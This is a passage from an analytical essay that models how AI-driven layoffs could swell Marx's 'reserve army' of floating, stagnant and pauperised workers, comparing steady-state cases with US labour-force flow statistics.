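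- stagnant: 0.40S = 0.15F, so S = 0.375F
- pauperism: 0.10P = 0.10F + 0.10S, so P = 1.375F
- floating: 0.85F = 100 + 0.10S + 0.05P = 100 + 0.106F, so F = 134

The stagnant group therefore has 50 members and pauperism has 185. Only about 18 people a year become paupers, compared with 114 who enter the floating group, but paupers remain paupers for ten years on average, while people in the floating group leave it after little more than one. Of every 100 people laid off, 91 eventually find a regular job.

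### Fewer regular jobs

Case 2 halves the share of people who find regular jobs. Of the job-seekers who no longer find one, half take irregular work and half keep looking, while people in the stagnant group who no longer find one stay in that group. Case 3 also removes irregular work, as could happen if clients give it to AI. Of all job-seekers, 30 per cent would have taken that work, but now 20 per cent fall into pauperism and 10 per cent keep looking.

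| Of people in this group, each year | Regular job | Floating | Stagnant | Pauperism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating, case 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Stagnant, case 2 | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Floating, case 3 | 30% | 40% | 0 | 30% |

The same equations give these steady states:

| | Floating | Stagnant | Pauperism | Total | Eventually find a regular job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 134 | 50 | 185 | 370 | 91 in 100 |
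| Case 2 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 80 in 100 |
| Case 3 | 222 | 0 | 667 | 889 | 67 in 100 |

Halving the chance of finding a regular job more than doubles the reserve army, even though employers lay off no more people than before. Most of those laid off still return to regular work eventually, but it takes them much longer.

The result for case 3 depends heavily on what people do when irregular work disappears. If they all kept looking for work and none fell into pauperism as a result, the floating group and pauperism would each contain 286 people.

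Paupers also take a long time to become the largest group. If all three groups start empty, case 2 produces 156 job-seekers, 104 people in irregular work and 62 paupers after five years of layoffs. After ten years the numbers are 173, 156 and 158, and paupers outnumber job-seekers only in the twelfth year. A survey taken early in a wave of AI layoffs would therefore find mostly job-seekers, even if most of the reserve army would later be paupers. If the latent group started with only 1,000 members, the layoffs would end after ten years and the groups would never reach their steady state.

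### After the layoffs stop

Suppose case 2 has reached its steady state when the exposed jobs run out.

| Years since the last layoffs | Floating | Stagnant | Pauperism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 5 | 44 | 96 | 338 |
| 10 | 27 | 44 | 242 |

The floating group halves within a year because it has lost its main supply of new members. By the fifth year, two-thirds of the remaining job-seekers have come from irregular work or pauperism in the previous twelve months. Pauperism shrinks slowly because few people leave it and some people in the other groups still fall into it.

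### How many paupers look for work again

Paupers are the largest group in all three cases, mainly because only 5 per cent of them resume searching each year. If 25 per cent did so in case 2, with 5 per cent still reaching pension age and 70 per cent remaining paupers, the steady state would be 231 job-seekers, 231 people in irregular work and 154 paupers. Paupers would then be the smallest group. The other two groups would grow because many former paupers would spend time in them before finding a regular job.

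At a rate of 15 per cent, all three groups have 222 members. Above that rate, pauperism is smaller than the stagnant group.

The floating group's rank also depends on when the count is taken. These figures describe the moment just after the year's 100 layoffs. Just before them, the floating group would have 131 members instead of 231 and would be the smallest. If the layoffs then stopped for good, 67 people would remain in the floating group after five years, 124 in the stagnant group and 104 in pauperism. The stagnant group would be the largest, although pauperism would still have shrunk by the smallest proportion.

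### Comparison with American labour force flows

About three-quarters of the households in the American household survey are interviewed in consecutive months, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics can see who has moved between employment, unemployment and being outside the labour force. According to the bureau's *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026), 26 per cent of the 7.1 million people unemployed in September had work in October, 52 per cent were still unemployed and 22 per cent had left the labour force. In the bureau's figures for the previous four months, the share finding work varied between 24 and 26 per cent and the share leaving the labour force between 20 and 25 per cent.

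Multiplying these monthly rates together does not give reliable yearly rates. If everyone had the same 52 per cent chance of staying unemployed each month, only about 2,400 of the 6.4 million people unemployed in November 2026 would have been out of work for a year or more. The actual number was 1.15 million, or 17.9 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed total and full-time workers by duration of unemployment* (2026).

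One reason is that some people find work quickly while others stay unemployed for a long time. The survey also exaggerates movement in and out of work, as Krueger, Cramer and Cho explain in *Are the Long-Term Unemployed on the Margins of the Labor Market?* (2014). If an interviewer wrongly records an unemployed person as employed one month and correctly records them as unemployed the next, that person appears to have found a job and lost it.

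Figures for the same people a year apart match the model better. The table compares the model's floating group with 2012–13 figures from *How Attached to the Labor Market Are the Long-Term Unemployed?* (2014), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. People in the stagnant group count as employed here, as they would in the survey.

| A year later | Employed | Unemployed | Outside the labour force |
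|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: short-term unemployed | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| Survey: long-term unemployed | 36% | 30% | 34% |
| Model: floating group, case 1 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Model: floating group, case 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Even in case 2, more people are in work than the survey found. The job market was weak in 2012–13, but even before the recession of 2008–09, the employed shares were only about 55 and 40 per cent. The model's 10 per cent is harder to check because many people outside the labour force are not paupers.

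The survey does not record whether a job is regular in Marx's sense, but Krueger and colleagues provide a rough guide. They counted people as having steady full-time work if they held a full-time job for four months in a row, starting a year after the first interview. Between 2008 and 2012, only 14 per cent of the short-term unemployed and 11 per cent of the long-term unemployed met this standard. The 30 per cent in case 2 is generous by comparison, though the standard leaves out regular part-time jobs and the period includes a severe recession.

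Liberty Street Economics found that slightly under half of unemployed people who found a job were working full-time, compared with 81 per cent of all American workers. If the same share applies to the 52 per cent of the short-term unemployed who were employed a year later, about a quarter of the short-term unemployed had full-time jobs and another quarter had part-time jobs. That is closer to case 2, where equal numbers of job-seekers enter regular and irregular work, than to case 1, where four times as many enter regular work as irregular work. But part-time work can be regular, so treating it all as irregular probably overstates the size of the stagnant group.

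Recent US unemployment figures look more like case 1 than case 2. In the steady state, 15 per cent of job-seekers in case 1 were already looking a year earlier, compared with 30 per cent in case 2. The closest published measure is the share of unemployed Americans who had been out of work for at least a year, which was 17.9 per cent in November 2026. That share had risen from 15.4 per cent a year earlier, mainly because fewer people had recently become unemployed. The number out of work for a year or more hardly changed.

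Unemployed people are finding work more slowly, though the rate has fallen by much less than half. According to Petrosky-Nadeau (2026), about 28 per cent of them found work each month before the pandemic. Since 2024 the rate has been about 24 per cent for those aged 16 to 24 and 26 per cent for those aged 25 to 54. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (2026) attributes almost all of the recent rise in long-term unemployment to people leaving unemployment more slowly, because job losses remain low. This is how the reserve army grows in case 2. The slowdown was greatest for people who had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, a pattern previously seen only in recessions.

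AI may explain some of it. The Richmond Fed's *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026) reports larger declines in job-finding rates among workers from highly exposed occupations. But less exposed workers account for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023, and it concludes that AI exposure is an important factor but not the dominant one.

The most relevant figures for paupers are those for people outside the labour force. In 2013, Liberty Street Economics found that 38 per cent of those who wanted a job had found work or started looking a year later, compared with 9 per cent of those who did not want one. Both shares are higher than the 5 per cent of paupers who resume searching in the three cases. If about a fifth of paupers behaved like the people who wanted a job and the rest like those who did not, 15 per cent would return to the labour force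 each year, which is the dividing line in case 2.

Paupers may do worse than either group, however. Many people outside the labour force are students who will finish a course or parents whose children will start school, whereas someone who has lived on relief for eight years has no similar date when they can expect to return to work. A return rate of 5 per cent is plausible if most paupers are old or ill, but it is probably too low for people who recently lost an office job and could still do one.

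### What it would take to estimate the rates

Basu used the same American survey to estimate flows between employment and the reserve army. Between 1990 and 2011, they averaged about 3.9 per cent of the labour force a month in each direction. The October 2026 figures are similar, with 3.8 per cent leaving employment and 4.0 per cent entering it. But these totals include students who take summer jobs and people who retire, so they are too broad to measure the reserve army. As Basu points out, they also combine workers replaced by machinery with those who lost jobs because of recessions, bankruptcies or relocation. He suggests separating the two groups to test Marx's theory.

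To estimate the model's rates, researchers would need to follow people for at least five years after they lost AI-exposed jobs. They would have to know why each job ended, how much each person worked and earned each month, whether she was looking for a job and what she lived on. Tax and benefit records could show earnings and relief payments, but only interviews could establish whether someone was still searching or why she had stopped.

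The sample would also need roughly 540 paupers to measure a return rate of about 15 per cent to within 3 points. The official survey of displaced workers includes only about 70 former office staff in all, each interviewed about their job loss only once.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, any regular job counts as an escape, even one at half the old salary. In case 2, 80 people a year find regular jobs. If half of them take worse jobs than they had before and stay in them for ten years, 400 people will be in occupational downgrading at any time, as many as are in pauperism.

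The model also sends everyone through the floating group. But in October 2026, 4.9 million Americans went straight from a job to being outside the labour force, about three times as many as became unemployed, and 5.0 million went straight from outside it into a job. The model also leaves out graduates whom offices never hire, because it starts with layoffs. Fofanah's simulation, in which unemployment rose most when firms dismissed nobody, suggests that this omission could be serious. That result held even when each AI system applied for one job at a time instead of five.

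Fixed rates also don't account for how long a person has been out of work. Krueger and colleagues estimated that Americans who became unemployed in 2008–12 had a 19 per cent chance, at the start of unemployment, of having steady full-time work a year later. That chance was 11 per cent for those who had been unemployed for seven months and 6 per cent for those unemployed for two years. Economists disagree about whether long unemployment itself reduces people's chances or whether those with the best prospects leave unemployment first. If long unemployment does reduce people's chances, a temporary shortage of jobs could leave them hard to employ even after vacancies returned.

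Business cycles also change the rates. In the two recessions before 2013, the share of long-term unemployed Americans leaving the labour force each month fell by about 10 percentage points, and it tended to rise again in recoveries. Krueger and colleagues think this was partly because the government extended unemployment insurance. The floating group therefore grows in a recession, and some of its members give up only when the economy is improving. Even if the rates stayed constant and employers in case 2 laid off an extra 100 people in one year, 40 would still be in the reserve army five years later, half of them as paupers.

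The calculation's most serious omission may be that people find it harder to leave the pool as it grows. Levy Yeyati estimates this effect for retraining. In his main scenario, a worker who loses her job at the peak of AI adoption costs society the equivalent of 1.22 years' average earnings because she is delayed or leaves the labour force. She also lengthens the queue for retraining, which costs other displaced workers 1.29 years' earnings. If the system could retrain twice as many people, the cost to others would fall to 0.31 years.

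In a model with fixed rates, doubling the layoffs doubles the size of every group. The result is different if layoffs in case 2 double to 200 a year while employers still offer only 80 regular jobs, 60 to job-seekers and 20 to people in irregular work. People who don't get one of these jobs stay in their group, and the other rates do not change. In the steady state, 120 people a year must then leave the reserve army by reaching pension age. Only 5 per cent of paupers reach that age each year, so there must be 2,400 of them, along with 1,000 job-seekers and 1,400 people in irregular work. Doubling the layoffs would make the reserve army six times as large, although it would take decades to reach that size and employers would probably create some extra jobs in response to so many applicants willing to accept low wages.
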